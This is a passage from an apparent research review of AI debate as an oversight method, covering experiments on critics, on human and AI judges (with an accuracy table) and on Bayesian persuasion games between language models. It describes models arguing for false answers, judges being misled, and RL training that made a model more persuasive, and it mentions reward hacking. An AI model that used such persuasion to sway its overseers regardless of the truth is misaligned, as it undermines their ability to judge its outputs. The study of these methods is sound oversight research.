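Where the critic helped, the share of wrong answers that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected about as many right answers as before. But five pairs are too few to support a general rule, and the two conditions always held or failed together, so we can't tell from the experiment which one matters more.

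Elasky and colleagues also removed the rebuttals, which made no measurable difference. In the three pairs that benefited from a critic, judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict 94 to 99 per cent of the time. However, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* found that a rebuttal helped a deliberately weakened judge. The result from Elasky and colleagues also doesn't refute the argument about deterrence, because their experiment didn't test whether debaters argue more honestly when they expect a rebuttal, and their models had not been trained on the outcome of the debates.

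### People and AI models judging debates about facts

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reported five experiments with 507 people and a larger set of experiments with AI judges. The debates covered 100 questions about little-known developments in science and technology. One question was whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flight or supported exploratory research. Someone who believes that supersonic airliners never existed will tend to choose the second answer, which is wrong. About half of the judges began with a false belief of this kind about the general topic.

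Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the opposing answers. They wrote simultaneously in each of three rounds, with up to 100 words per turn. The judges answered the question before and after reading the debate. The AI judges in the table had no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Accuracy before the debate | Accuracy after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
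| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. In a separate group of people who questioned a single AI adviser, accuracy was effectively unchanged, going from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

The evidence that people do better with a debate than with an adviser is weak. Carro and colleagues' main tests compare each group's accuracy before and after. The debate group happened to start well below 50 per cent, so even people who guessed again at random would have improved on average. The percentages also imply about 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the adviser group, so the nine-point difference in their final accuracy could easily be due to chance.

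The results for AI judges challenge the theory more clearly. Reading a debate cannot make a Bayesian judge with sound prior beliefs less accurate on average, because she could always keep her original answer. Gemma, however, became much less accurate. It resembles the judge in the cheap-talk example who was impressed by detail and would have done better to ignore both debaters.

Carro and colleagues also instructed some AI judges to hold a true or false general belief. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, reading a debate reinforced whichever belief it had. Accuracy rose from 91 to 93 per cent among judges with true beliefs and fell from 13 to 8 per cent among those with false ones. A single adviser had the opposite effect, lowering accuracy from 92 to 75 per cent in the first group and raising it from 11 to 21 per cent in the second. This may be because a debate always contains arguments for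 what the judge already believes, whereas an adviser may offer only arguments against it. But the judge's instructions were both to answer from its assigned perspective and to change its mind if it heard good enough reasons, so the results may partly reflect how the model resolved that conflict.

Human judges are not perfectly Bayesian either. In Michael and colleagues' debates between people, judges who said they were at least 95 per cent sure were right 88 per cent of the time.

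### Do language models act like the theory's senders?

The economic models also assume that the speaker chooses whatever message best serves its own interests. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, tested this in games based on Bayesian persuasion. One language model, the sender, tried to increase another model's support for a claim. The receiver, Llama-3.1-8B, rated its support on a seven-point scale before and after. The 475 claims came from online debates and earlier research on persuasion.

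Stronger models were more persuasive, and all of them were more persuasive with more turns. DeepSeek-R1 raised the receiver's support by 0.23 points with one message and by 1.27 points over three rounds. For GPT-4o the gains were 0.06 and 0.62. These results are for a single advocate with no opponent. In a debate, each extra round would also give the other side another turn.

Reinforcement learning made a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, more persuasive. The model was rewarded for changing the receiver's position, and its average gain over three rounds rose from 0.21 to 0.38. It also became more persuasive to two models it had not trained against. This supports the assumption that a sender learns to do what it is rewarded for.

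The evidence that models follow the specific strategies of Bayesian persuasion is weaker. In theory, a sender gains most when the receiver is undecided, because a small change in belief can then change the decision. Cheng and You found larger gains when the receiver's initial confidence in the claim was medium to high, which only partly matches this prediction. They also found that stronger models varied their messages more from round to round, which they interpret as the models adapting what they disclose. But a model can vary its wording without controlling how much it reveals.

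Unlike in the theory, the sender in Cheng and You's training games knew the state of the world before it wrote anything, so it did not have to commit in advance.

The receiver may not have been Bayesian either. A Bayesian's updated beliefs must average out to the original belief, so the average score on the seven-point scale would not have moved if scores simply tracked belief. It rose by 1.27 points, which suggests that the receiver gave too much weight to one-sided advocacy, although the way it turned beliefs into scores or the choice of claims could also have contributed. The 45 people who checked the receiver's changes of position usually found their direction and size reasonable, but this is a much looser standard than Bayes' rule.

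### Assumptions that remain untested

None of these experiments isolates the effect of a known last round. A direct test would use the same questions, debaters and number of rounds, and tell only half of the debaters when the debate would end. Researchers could then count false statements and withheld evidence separately, since the theory suggests that removing the deadline could reduce the first and increase the second. They would also need to set the number of rounds in advance, because a judge who chooses when to stop will tend to let debates on harder questions run longer.

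The experiments also don't show how debaters behave in equilibrium. Michael and colleagues' debaters were skilled people with a limited number of debates to learn from, while the AI debaters in the 2026 studies followed prompts and received no reward for winning. The rewards in the human debates were also not zero-sum. The two debaters' scores added up to −2 if the judge remained undecided and to about −3.5 if she was 90 per cent sure of either answer, so two debaters who cared about their combined score would have done best to keep her undecided.

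In the experiments with human judges, the researchers assigned each debater an answer to defend. This makes it easy to measure whether the honest side wins, but it leaves out a central part of Irving and colleagues' proposal, in which debaters choose their own answers and may both tell the truth. Elasky and colleagues' debaters did choose their positions, but nothing depended on whether they won.

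Finally, the opposing debaters in these experiments had access to the same information. The theory makes its most distinctive predictions about length and order when each debater controls different evidence. Researchers could create that situation by giving each debater a different half of the story.

A short argument could also usually settle the questions. Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem, but an honest debater in their experiment could often win by quoting a few lines. Barnes, who played both sides of a debate about two water pipes, was fairly sure that one argument was wrong but could not find the flaw.
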